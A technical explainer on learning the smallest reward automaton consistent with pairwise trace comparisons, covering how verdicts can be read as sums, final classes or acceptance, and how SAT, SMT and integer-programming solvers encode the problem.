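# Finding the smallest reward automaton that fits pairwise comparisons, with SAT, SMT and integer programming

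## Reward automata, traces and constraint solvers

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and, after each one, outputs a number that can depend on earlier events. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called a reward machine. In this branch of machine learning, an agent, such as a robot, tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes writing a reward machine by hand as laborious and prone to errors that lead to unintended robot behaviour. Several groups now try to infer the machine from data instead. One kind of data is the pairwise comparison, in which someone judges which of two runs of the agent was better.

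### Why some tasks need memory

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's current state and latest action, but many ordinary tasks break that assumption. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a well-known test case, an office grid of 12 by 9 cells, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. An agent that arrives in the office with coffee should get the reward, and one that arrives without it should not. Both stand on the same cell, so a rule based only on the cell cannot reward them correctly.

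The automaton records the missing fact. A labelling function maps each step the agent takes to an event label such as "coffee" or "office", or to an empty label if nothing of interest happens. The sequence of labels from one run is a trace. In the example from Parac and colleagues, the agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back and walks down twice, which gives the trace (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office).

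Two states are enough for this errand. The automaton starts in the state "no coffee". From there, the event "coffee" moves it to the state "has coffee" with reward 0, and from "has coffee" the event "office" moves it back with reward 1. Every other event leaves the state unchanged and gives reward 0. On the trace "coffee, office", the automaton moves to "has coffee" and back, for a total reward of 1. On "office, coffee", it stays in "no coffee" after the first event and moves to "has coffee" after the second, for a total reward of 0.

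Once the agent tracks both its cell and the automaton's current state, the reward again depends only on the present, and standard learning algorithms apply. The automaton's memory is finite, though, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, show that these machines can tell histories apart only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. These patterns include sequences, loops and conditions such as "without stepping on a decoration", but the reward cannot depend on an unlimited count of visits to some place.

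### Rewards on arrows, rewards on states

The transition structure of a reward automaton consists of a finite set of states *U*, a start state *u*₀, a set of event labels Σ and a transition rule δ that takes a state and a label to the next state. The automaton also has a rule for assigning rewards. In the drawing above, each reward is on an arrow, so it depends on both the state and the event, *r*(*u*, *e*). This kind of automaton is called a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, the reward depends only on the state, *r*(*u*), and the automaton gives it whenever it is in that state.

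Each form can be converted into the other, but the number of states may change. The coffee errand needs three states as a Moore machine: "no coffee" and "has coffee", which give a reward of 0, and "just delivered", which gives 1. The third state has the same transitions as "no coffee" and is separate only because its reward differs. A claim that an automaton is the smallest therefore applies to only one form. A Moore machine also gives a reward for its start state, before any event, so a trace of *k* events yields *k* + 1 rewards. The extra reward is the same for every trace and cancels when two totals are compared.

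The return of a trace is the total reward along it, with later rewards weighted by a discount factor γ of at most 1. If the automaton outputs rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, …, the return is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and the return is a plain sum when γ = 1. The trace "coffee, office" has return 1 when γ = 1 and 0.9 when γ = 0.9.

### Comparisons in, a small automaton out

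Each comparison in the data consists of two traces and a verdict that the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) also allows the verdict "incomparable". An automaton is consistent with the data if it matches every verdict, whether traces are compared by return, final state or success at the task. The aim is to find a consistent automaton with as few states as possible.

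Without the requirement for few states, the problem would be trivial, because a prefix tree would solve it. The prefix tree for the traces "coffee, office", "coffee, mail, office" and "office, coffee" starts from a root and adds a branch for each event, with traces sharing branches for as long as they begin alike. It has seven nodes, one for each distinct beginning (including the empty one), whereas three separate chains would have ten. If the tree is used as an automaton with its own reward on every branch, the reward on the last branch of each trace can set that trace's return to any value, so the tree fits any consistent set of verdicts. But it does not generalise to traces outside the data. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026) make the same point about automata that accept or reject traces in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, where they note that an automaton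 accepting exactly the positive examples is correct on the sample but generalises to nothing.

Forcing many tree nodes to share few states produces predictions about new traces. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, call this an Occam's razor strategy. Their proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy depends on always inferring a smallest machine. A person can also read and check a small automaton, as with the two circles above.

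A larger automaton also gives an agent more to learn. In the office grid, an agent that learns separately for every combination of cell, action and automaton state has 12 × 9 × 4 = 432 entries for each automaton state, so 864 with two states and 4,320 with ten. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) describes a method that reduces this work by learning the environment's transitions once and reusing them in every automaton state, but a term in its bound on the experience needed still grows with the number of states. The paper takes the automaton as given, so it is an inference from the bound that a smaller automaton makes learning faster. That inference seems safe when the two automata being compared always give the same rewards.

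The smallest automaton can also be too small to be useful. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes an agent that sees only the room it is in and presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. A one-state machine predicts the reward perfectly by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. However, the agent also needs to remember whether a cookie is out there and which room it has ruled out, and the machine that tracks this has four states. The smallest automaton that fits a few comparisons may also be much smaller than the one that describes the teacher's whole ordering, and even finding the smallest one for a given set of comparisons is computationally hard in general.

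### Why ask for comparisons

A teacher could instead attach a number to each trace, which would give the learner more information than a verdict does. The case for comparisons is that people are better at them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), which introduces the system Remap, cites earlier work for this and suggests that people have trouble with numbers because there are so many to choose from. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) adds that people mislabel less often when they rank two examples than when they judge whether a single example is acceptable. The support for this is somewhat indirect, because one of the three studies that paper cites concerns rating biomedical images and another concerns measurement in developmental research, rather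 than judging event sequences.

There are also practical reasons to use comparisons instead of exact values. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), the Quintic paper, points out that exact values are hard to collect when the behaviour in question is rare or dangerous. Comparisons can also be obtained without asking anyone for them. The Remap paper gives the hypothetical example of ranking drivers' reactions to debris on the road by how often each appears in dashcam footage.

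A learner needs more answers if it asks for comparisons instead of asking about single traces. In a simulated experiment by Shah and colleagues, where the learner could choose between the two kinds of question, it needed about two extra comparisons on average for each single-trace question it avoided.

### What a solver takes in and gives back

A constraint solver is a general-purpose program that takes a list of conditions and returns either values that satisfy all of them or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. Solvers differ in the kinds of conditions they accept.

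A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables. A typical variable for an unknown automaton stands for "event *e* leads from state *i* to state *j*", and one set of conditions requires that, for each *i* and *e*, this be true for exactly one *j*. Xu and colleagues start from traces with known rewards and build, for each number *k*, a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some machine with *k* states fits the data. The values that satisfy the formula specify the machine's transitions.

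An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") accepts arithmetic as well, so the unknown rewards can enter as ordinary numbers. A small case shows it at work. Suppose better means a larger return, γ = 0.9, and the automaton has a single state, which pays *c* for coffee and *o* for office. A teacher prefers "coffee, office" to "office, coffee". The condition is

*c* + 0.9*o* > *o* + 0.9*c*,

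which simplifies to *c* > *o*, and a solver might return *c* = 1, *o* = 0. The teacher then says that "coffee, office" also beats "coffee, coffee". That adds *c* + 0.9*o* > *c* + 0.9*c*, or *o* > *c*, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With a second state allowed, the two-circle automaton fits both verdicts, since its returns for the three traces are 0.9, 0 and 0. (Under a plain sum the first verdict is enough to rule out a single state, because *c* + *o* cannot exceed *o* + *c*.)

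An "unsatisfiable" result proves that no one-state automaton fits the comparisons, so a learner that then finds a two-state solution can call it the smallest. Failed guesses or a solver timeout would not prove this. The result may mean that the automaton has too few states, or that the verdicts contradict each other. If a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, adding states will not help. Many solvers can report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that cannot all be satisfied together. Shah and colleagues use it to find which of a teacher's answers to drop or query again.

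MaxSMT is a variant of SMT in which the user marks some conditions as compulsory and others as optional. The solver satisfies all the compulsory conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can, with weights if some matter more. The user can make doubtful verdicts optional, for example. In Quintic, Hsiung and colleagues instead use a MaxSMT objective to steer the search through candidate automata.

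A mixed-integer program can express similar problems using linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a true-or-false choice between arrows, while the rewards can still be fractions. The solver also takes a quantity to minimise or maximise, and it returns the best solution or reports that none exists. *Learning Reward Machines* includes a model of this type for finding a machine with at most a set number of states.

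### Fixed data or chosen questions

In passive learning, the learner works from a fixed data set. This suits cases where records already exist, and *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) describes constraint solving as a popular method for passive learning. Rahmani and Fu work in this setting. In active learning, the learner chooses traces and queries a teacher about them, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) reports that passive learning from randomly generated inputs needed a significantly larger data set to cover the same behaviour.

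Most active methods descend from L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Its learner asks whether a given trace belongs to the target set (a membership query) and whether its current automaton is correct. Remap and Quintic replace the membership query with a preference query: the learner presents two traces, and the teacher says which is better or that they are equal. Shah and colleagues keep both kinds of query and let the learner choose between them.

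The other question is the equivalence query, in which the learner presents a whole automaton and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a trace that the automaton values wrongly. In Remap and Quintic, the teacher also gives feedback with the counterexample. Strong feedback gives the trace's correct value, while weak feedback indicates only that the proposed value is wrong. With strong feedback, the learner no longer works from comparisons alone, since the teacher must sometimes supply a number.

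To answer an equivalence query, a teacher must judge the automaton on infinitely many traces. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes this as almost always infeasible for practical systems. The usual substitute is to draw traces at random, check the automaton on each, and accept it if no error turns up. This gives a weaker guarantee, known in learning theory as "probably approximately correct", that with high probability the automaton errs on at most a small fraction of traces drawn in the same way. The check can miss errors on traces that the sampling rarely produces.

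## What a comparison says about the automaton

A teacher's judgment that one trace is better than another constrains the unknown automaton only once "better" is defined. It could mean that the trace earns a larger total reward, that it ends in a better condition, or only that a failed run never beats a successful one. The definition determines which automata fit the data and how many states the smallest one has.

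### Four readings

Let *x* be a trace of events *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ that takes the automaton from its start state *u*₀ through states *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ. Suppose the teacher says that another trace, *y*, is better than *x*.

Under the undiscounted-sum reading, this verdict means *G*(*y*) > *G*(*x*), where *G* is the return with γ = 1. The discounted-sum reading uses the same inequality with γ < 1. Quintic handles both kinds of sum, although Hsiung and colleagues put the rewards on states instead of transitions.

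The final-class reading gives every state *u* a class κ(*u*) and compares only the states in which the two traces end. The verdict means that the last state of *y* has a higher class than the last state of *x*. Earlier events can still matter, because the state may record them. For instance, if no event leaves a low-class "crashed" state, every trace containing a crash ends there and gets the same low class. For Remap, Hsiung and colleagues suggest ordered classes such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal.

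The acceptance reading assumes much less. Let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the automaton accepts trace *x* and 0 if it rejects it. The verdict means only that *A*(*x*) ≤ *A*(*y*). Shah and colleagues call preferences of this kind "membership-respecting". The verdict excludes only one of the four ways to label the two traces, accepting *x* and rejecting *y*. A final-class automaton with just the classes "fail" and "succeed" would have to put *x* in "fail" and *y* in "succeed", which excludes three of the four.

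A verdict of "equal" means that the two traces have the same return, the same final class, or the same result from the acceptance test, depending on the case.

### Coffee before office

Let *c* and *o* be the events coffee and office, and let ε be the empty trace. In three comparisons, the teacher prefers *co* to *oc*, to *o*, and to ε.

A one-state automaton that accepts everything satisfies the acceptance reading, since *A* is then 1 for all four traces. A one-state automaton that rejects everything also satisfies it. Shah and colleagues point out that these two automata fit any set of preferences, so comparisons alone can never exclude them. The learner also needs some traces that the teacher has labelled as successes or failures. The labels "*co* succeeds" and "ε fails" are enough to force a second state.

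With an undiscounted sum, the automaton needs two states, because a single state gives *co* and *oc* the same total. The two-state automaton for the coffee errand in the introduction fits the comparisons, giving *co* a return of 1 and the other three traces a return of 0.

Two states also suffice if rewards are attached to states, although the errand itself needs three in that form. The automaton starts in a state that gives reward 0 and moves at the first *c* to a state that gives reward 1, where it stays. The returns are then 2 for *co*, 1 for *oc* and 0 for *o* and ε. This automaton fits all three comparisons and is minimal for them, but it describes the errand poorly because it rewards the agent for every step after finding coffee, whether or not the agent delivers any.

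With discounting, one state is enough again when the rewards are on arrows. The one-state solution from the introduction rewards coffee and gives nothing for the office, so *co* has a return of 1 and *oc* has a return of 0.9. It ranks *co* higher only because the coffee comes earlier.

The final-class reading needs three states. Suppose there were only two, the start state S and another state T. Since *co* beats ε, it must end in T, and T must have the higher class. The losing traces *o* and *oc* must therefore end in S. The event *o* leads from S back to S, so *oc* ends wherever *c* leads from S, which means that *c* also leads from S to S. But then *co* never leaves S, and the two-state automaton fails. With three states, *c* leads from "start" to "has coffee", *o* leads from there to "delivered", and every other event changes nothing. The classes are 0, 0 and 1. (If the class depended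 on the last arrow instead of the last state, two states would do.)

The table shows the values these automata give to the four traces in the data and to two that the teacher has not judged, *c* and *coco*. The discounted automaton uses γ = 0.9.

| Reading | States | ε | *o* | *oc* | *co* | *c* | *coco* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 1 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
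| Discounted sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Undiscounted sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Final class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The automata rank the new traces differently. The discounted one ranks fetching coffee and delivering it equally. The undiscounted one ranks two deliveries above one, while the final-class one ranks them equally because the errand is already done after the first. The teacher's three verdicts don't support any of these predictions over the others.

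### Turning final classes into sums

An automaton that fits under the final-class reading can be turned into one that fits under the undiscounted sum without adding a state, provided that the classes are numbers and the rewards are on arrows. Keep the transition structure and let each arrow pay the class of the new state minus the class of the old one:

*r*(*u*, *e*) = κ(δ(*u*, *e*)) − κ(*u*).

Along a trace, the return is

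[κ(*u*₁) − κ(*u*₀)] + [κ(*u*₂) − κ(*u*₁)] + … + [κ(*u*ₖ) − κ(*u*ₖ₋₁)] = κ(*u*ₖ) − κ(*u*₀).

Every intermediate class is added once and subtracted once, so the return is the final class minus the start class κ(*u*₀). The start class is the same for all traces, so the returns order the traces exactly as their final classes do. The smallest automaton under the undiscounted sum therefore never has more states than the smallest under a numeric final-class reading of the same data. In the coffee example, it has one state fewer.

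The converse is false. A teacher who wants as much coffee as possible prefers *c* to ε, *cc* to *c*, *ccc* to *cc* and so on. One state that gives a reward of 1 for every *c* reproduces all of these preferences. A final-class automaton needs a separate class for each number of coffees, so it needs *n* + 1 states to fit a chain of preferences that runs up to *n* coffees, and no finite final-class automaton can represent the whole ordering.

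The construction depends on the rewards being on arrows. Suppose the teacher cares only whether the agent has picked up coffee at some point. Two states are enough for the final classes, "not yet" and "yes". If the rewards are on states, the state that the automaton enters at the first *c* must give a nonzero reward, and no reward may follow. At the next event, the automaton cannot stay in that state, which would give the reward again, or return to the start, from which another *c* would do the same. It therefore needs a third state.

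Discounting can also put traces in the wrong order. With the reward γκ(δ(*u*, *e*)) − κ(*u*), the discounted return is γᵏκ(*u*ₖ) − κ(*u*₀), which depends on the trace's length, *k*. With γ = 0.9, a trace that reaches class 2 after ten events scores about 0.70 before subtracting κ(*u*₀), less than the 0.9 for a trace that reaches class 1 after one event. Spacing the classes further apart fixes this for a finite set of strict verdicts. For example, classes of 1, 3 and 9 keep the right order for all traces of up to ten events. Spacing does not fix verdicts of "equal" between traces of different lengths, because γᵏκ then takes different values unless κ is 0.

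Some reward schemes fall between a sum over the whole run and a judgement of its end. *World Potential Model* (2026) analyses one in which Φ measures progress towards a goal and a parameter ρ sets how much earlier progress counts. Over *H* steps without ordinary discounting, the part of the return that depends on progress is

(1 − ρ)[Φ(*x*₁) + ρΦ(*x*₂) + … + ρᴴ⁻²Φ(*x*_{H−1})] + ρᴴ⁻¹Φ(*x*_H).

At ρ = 1 only the final progress counts. In the paper's example, one run has progress 1, 1, 1 and another has 0, 0, 1. The formula gives the first run a score of 1 and the second a score of ρ², so they tie at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 the first run, which progresses earlier, scores higher, with 1 against 0.25.

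### Traces that cannot be compared

The sums and the numeric classes order traces by a total preorder. This is a relation "at least as good as" that is reflexive (every trace is at least as good as itself), transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*) and total (of any two traces, at least one is at least as good as the other). A preorder need not be total, so it allows a teacher to regard two traces as incomparable.

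Rahmani and Fu give the final classes a partial order, so two outcomes can be left unranked against each other. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The supervisor most prefers that it pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between, pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids, and the supervisor ranks neither above the other.

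Recording "incomparable" as "equal" can contradict the teacher's other answers. Suppose a teacher prefers two delivered coffees to one and cannot compare either with a delivered letter. Recording both refusals as "equal" makes two coffees equal to the letter and the letter equal to one coffee, which contradicts the stated preference. A learner that uses numbers can safely drop the incomparable pairs, but its automaton will then rank traces that the teacher declined to rank.

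In Rahmani and Fu's learner, an "incomparable" verdict means that the two traces must end in classes that the partial order does not rank against each other. Under the acceptance reading, the verdict excludes nothing. When a person answers "can't tell", they may mean that the two runs are incomparable or only that they are unsure. The two large experiments with people described below discard such answers.

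### Verdicts that come from an automaton

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction. It uses a known automaton for the task, instead of a human judge, to rank the runs in each pair by one of two scores, then fits a reward function to the rankings.

The subtask score is

score = *w*ₛ*N*ₛ − *w*_d*d*,

where *N*ₛ is the number of subtasks completed in the right order and *d* is the distance from the agent's last position to the next subtask. The weight *w*ₛ is much larger than *w*_d, so distance matters mainly between runs that have completed equally many subtasks. With weights of 100 and 1, an agent that has coffee and stops three cells from the office scores 97, and one that has no coffee and stands five cells from the machine scores −5. This is close to a final-class reading when the automaton's state records how many subtasks are complete. The distance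 term goes beyond it, because it depends on the agent's position. Two runs can have the same trace and different scores, so an automaton that reads only traces could not reproduce all the verdicts.

A run's transition-value score is the total value of the automaton's arrows that it follows. To obtain these values, Alinejad and colleagues first train an agent on the same task in a simpler environment. The agent learns a Q-value for each situation and action, which estimates the total reward still to come. An arrow's value is the average Q-value over all the steps at which the agent followed it. The paper also gives a combined score that adds the transition-value score, with its own weight, to the subtask score.

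Adding Q-values along a run counts later rewards more than once, because each Q-value already includes them. Suppose a single delivery is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. Picking up the coffee has a Q-value of 0.9, waiting for a step with the coffee also has 0.9, and delivering it has 1. A run that delivers without waiting scores 1.9 and a run that waits once scores 2.8, so the slower run gets the higher score. Comparing runs of equal length, or penalising the agent for each step, would reduce this effect. Alinejad and colleagues report that, in their own environments, the scores correlate strongly with total reward and task completion.

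Whichever score produces the verdicts, RLAF fits the reward by comparing the runs' returns, which are discounted sums of reward. Its loss function adds a penalty whenever the preferred run's return does not exceed the other run's by a set margin. RLAF thus treats the verdicts as comparisons of discounted returns, even though they come from a different score. To handle this mismatch, the paper's convergence theorem assumes that some learnable reward gives returns in the same order as the verdicts.

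### Matching the question to the reading

If the teacher is a person, the question can be worded to suit the reading. For the undiscounted sum, it could be "Which run earned more in total?" This reading works best when gains and losses add up, as with deliveries in a shift, and the teacher knows what each is worth. The automaton needs few states for such tasks, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use its rewards directly.

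Discounting makes sense if the person also cares how soon things happen. A suitable question would be "Which run would you rather have, given that sooner is better?", but the person and the learner must agree on how much better sooner is. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at the fifth step has a discounted value of 1.31, which is more than a reward of 1 at the first step. With γ = 0.8, its value is only 0.82, so the earlier reward is preferred.

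When comparisons are between final classes, the natural question to ask is "Which run ended up better?" This reading fits best when nothing earlier in a run can make up for a bad result. If rewards are summed and a driver can earn a small reward repeatedly, a long enough trace will outweigh any finite penalty for a fatal crash. An automaton with a "fatal" class prevents this, because rewards earned before the crash don't change the run's class.

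The acceptance reading works with almost any question, even a plain "Which do you prefer?" A person may prefer one successful run to another because it was quicker, or one failure to another because it came closer to succeeding, and neither answer misleads the learner. An answer misleads it only when the person prefers a failure to a success, for example by choosing a quick run that skipped the last step. However, the learner gets less information from each answer under this reading, and it also needs labelled traces.

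### Do people add up rewards?

The experiments on Quintic do not show which reading describes people, because a program answered the learner's questions using the same kind of value the learner assumed. The best evidence comes from work on learning ordinary reward functions from human feedback, where researchers usually assume people favour the larger sum with some random error.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with a game in which a van drives across a 10 by 10 grid. The player loses 1 or 2 points for most moves and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught people these values as amounts of money and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50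 people.

They compared the sum with regret, which measures how far a stretch of driving falls short of the best possible play. If *V*(*s*) is the most reward still obtainable from situation *s*, and actions have no random effects, then

regret = *V*(start) − (sum of rewards + *V*(end)).

Regret predicted the answers better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, against 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. For a given difference between the sums, people tended to favour the stretch with the better change from start to end. In the paper's illustration, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum so far, but the paper predicts that most readers will prefer the second.

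If *V* depends only on the automaton's state, the same transition structure also fits a teacher who compares by regret, under the undiscounted sum but with different rewards. Adding *V*(new state) − *V*(old state) to each reward makes the intermediate values cancel, as they did above for final classes. The return is then the original sum plus *V*(end) − *V*(start), which is the regret with its sign reversed.

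Suppose that in the coffee errand each event has a reward of −0.1, and the delivery adds 1 and ends the errand. The traces *c* and *o* both have a return of −0.1, but the agent can still earn 0.9 after *c* and only 0.8 after *o*, so a teacher who looks ahead prefers *c*. The adjusted rewards are 0 for each correct event and −0.1 for each wasted one. They give the empty trace ε and the finished errand *co* the same return, since neither contains a mistake, but the teacher in the earlier example preferred *co*. In a real task, *V* would usually also depend on the agent's position, and relabelling a small automaton's arrows could not capture that.

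Sum and regret agree when both runs start in the same situation, both are finished, and actions have no random effects. Showing people complete runs from a common start is therefore a simple way to make it safer to interpret their verdicts as comparisons of sums. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this argument to justify simulating human verdicts on whole runs by comparing the runs' sums. However, long runs are hard to judge. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of comparing hours of driving.

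For short stretches, Assmus and colleagues propose adding to the sum an estimate of what the agent will earn later if it keeps behaving as it has so far. A person may be able to judge this without knowing the best possible play, which they would need to know to judge regret. Assmus and colleagues rely on Knox and colleagues' finding and add no human data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar model, the sum plus the anticipated value of the last situation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished runs by imagining how the runs will continue.

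People can also be led to judge stretches by their sums. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in a similar delivery game. Displaying each stretch's sum made the answers fit the sum reading significantly better (39 people, against 42 who saw no numbers), and so did teaching people to calculate it (10 people in each group). Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but significant effect (9 people in each group). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. The paper also reports that people's untrained answers already fit regret fairly well.

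Better agreement with the sum did not always lead to better rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned a reward function from the answers of people trained to add up rewards, and it performed comparatively poorly. They attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right rewards from sums. People also do not always choose the higher total when it is displayed. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the return of each robot movement above its animation, yet in some comparisons most of them chose the movement with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These were selected cases, and five volunteers are too few to show how often this happens.

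Psychologists have found other departures from summing when people judge their past experiences. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that such judgements look more like averages than sums, so duration has little effect. *Affective integration in climate change communication* describes a well-known experiment in which people preferred a longer spell with a hand in painfully cold water to a shorter one if the longer spell ended less painfully. It also cites meta-analytic evidence that the most intense moment and the end strongly influence judgements. The pattern seems weaker for ordinary life. A study cited in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* found that the average feeling over a day, weighted by duration, best predicted how people later rated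 the day, and that endings hardly mattered. Judging a robot's event log differs from remembering pain, so these results are only a reason for caution.

A final-class automaton can represent judgements based on a trace's worst moment and its ending if its states record both. With three grades of event, there are six possible combinations, so the automaton needs few states. Judgements based on averages are even easier to represent when the traces have equal lengths, because the average then ranks them in the same order as the sum.

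Comparisons between traces of equal length, however, cannot detect a constant added to every reward, because it changes both undiscounted returns by the same amount. Knox and colleagues show how much this can matter in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. A reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry to the goal, while +1 per step makes it stay away for as long as possible. Comparisons between traces of different lengths can distinguish these two rewards, but in those comparisons people who average rewards will give answers that a sum cannot explain.

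Even if a teacher always prefers the higher total reward, their verdicts may not determine the best action, because a verdict shows which of two returns is larger but not by how much. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some positive amount. A teacher who compares the three outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whatever the prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so two automata that assign 9 and 11 to winning fit the same verdicts but lead to opposite actions.

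## Known transitions: each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards

The rewards are easiest to find when the learner already knows the transition structure. Under both sum readings, each comparison then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A designer may know that a robot has to remember whether it is carrying coffee without knowing how much reward each event should give. The structure can also come from an earlier stage of learning. Shehab and colleagues, for example, use a SAT solver to find the transitions from pairs of runs that must lead to different automaton states. They treat the rewards as a separate problem and refer to existing methods that infer them from the agent's policy, but comparisons can serve the same purpose.

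### Counting transitions

Let *w* be the list of unknown rewards, one for each arrow of the automaton, and let *n*(*x*) be the list of how many times trace *x* uses each arrow. To get the undiscounted return, multiply each count by its reward and add up the results. This is the dot product *w*·*n*(*x*). If the teacher prefers *y* to *x*, the rewards must satisfy

*w*·(*n*(*y*) − *n*(*x*)) > 0.

The two-state coffee automaton has four arrows. With N for "no coffee" and H for "has coffee", the four traces from the earlier example have these counts:

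| Trace | *w*₁: coffee from N | *w*₂: office from N | *w*₃: coffee from H | *w*₄: office from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *co* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *oc* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *o* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher preferred *co* to each of the other three, which gives

*w*₄ − *w*₂ > 0,  *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₄ > 0,  *w*₁ + *w*₄ > 0.

The first inequality requires an office visit to give a higher reward with coffee than without it. The reward *w*₃ appears in none of the inequalities because no trace visits the coffee machine while the agent already has coffee.

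An automaton with |*U*| states and |Σ| events has |*U*| × |Σ| unknown rewards. Each verdict adds one inequality, or the equation *w*·(*n*(*y*) − *n*(*x*)) = 0 if the verdict is "equal". Longer traces change the counts but add no unknowns. If the rewards are on states, *n*(*x*) counts how often the trace enters each state, and the coffee automaton has two unknowns instead of four.

With discounting, using an arrow at the *t*-th event of the trace adds γᵗ⁻¹ to its count instead of 1. For γ = 0.9, *n*(*co*) is (1, 0, 0, 0.9) and *n*(*oc*) is (0.9, 1, 0, 0), so the first verdict becomes

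0.1*w*₁ − *w*₂ + 0.9*w*₄ > 0.

In Quintic, Hsiung and colleagues discount the first event as well, so its weight is γ. This multiplies every event's contribution by γ, which doesn't change the result of any comparison. The learner must know γ in advance, because the inequality is no longer linear if γ is also unknown. It is also nonlinear if the transitions are unknown, because the counts then depend on them. In that case, the learner needs the SMT or integer-programming encodings of the next section.

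In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same discounted counts to learn ordinary reward functions, but they count pairs of environment state and action instead of arrows. They tested the method in simulated environments with ten states and two actions. As the number of comparisons grew, its error fell faster than that of a standard method, which assumes that the teacher's mistakes follow a particular random pattern. However, the simulated "greedy" teacher always picked the larger return, which is the best case for a method based on inequalities.

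### Why "at least 1" can replace "more than 0"

A linear program is a mixed-integer program without the whole-number variables. Solvers for linear programs are fast, but they accept only "at least" inequalities, not "more than". If each inequality were weakened to "at least 0", rewards of 0 everywhere would satisfy every comparison, and a search for the smallest automaton would always stop at one state.

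The usual solution is to require a margin of 1:

*w*·(*n*(winner) − *n*(loser)) ≥ 1.

This excludes no automaton as long as the rewards can be any real numbers. Suppose some rewards satisfy all the strict inequalities, and let *m* be the smallest of the left-hand sides. Then *m* is positive, and dividing every reward by *m* makes all the left-hand sides at least 1. Verdicts of "equal" still hold, since 0 divided by *m* is 0. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) uses this scaling to reduce strict inequalities to non-strict ones.

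The argument works only for a finite list of comparisons. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a teacher prefers coffee after *k* idle steps to coffee after *k* + 1 idle steps, for every *k*. If idle steps have zero reward, the difference in return is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ times the reward for coffee. This shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows, so no scaling of the rewards keeps every difference above 1.

The argument also fails if the rewards are bounded. Take two events *a* and *b*, no discounting, and a teacher who prefers *a* to *bb* and *b* to ε. A one-state automaton fits if the rewards for *a* and *b* are 3 and 1, or 0.9 and 0.3. Now suppose the user restricts rewards to the range from −1 to 1 but keeps the margin of 1. The second preference then requires a reward of exactly 1 for *b*, so the first requires at least 3 for *a*, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With two states, the solver can find an automaton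 that gives 1 for the first event and −1 for a *b* after it. The returns are 1 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *bb*. A learner that tries one state and then two would wrongly report two states as the minimum, even though one state fits with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3.

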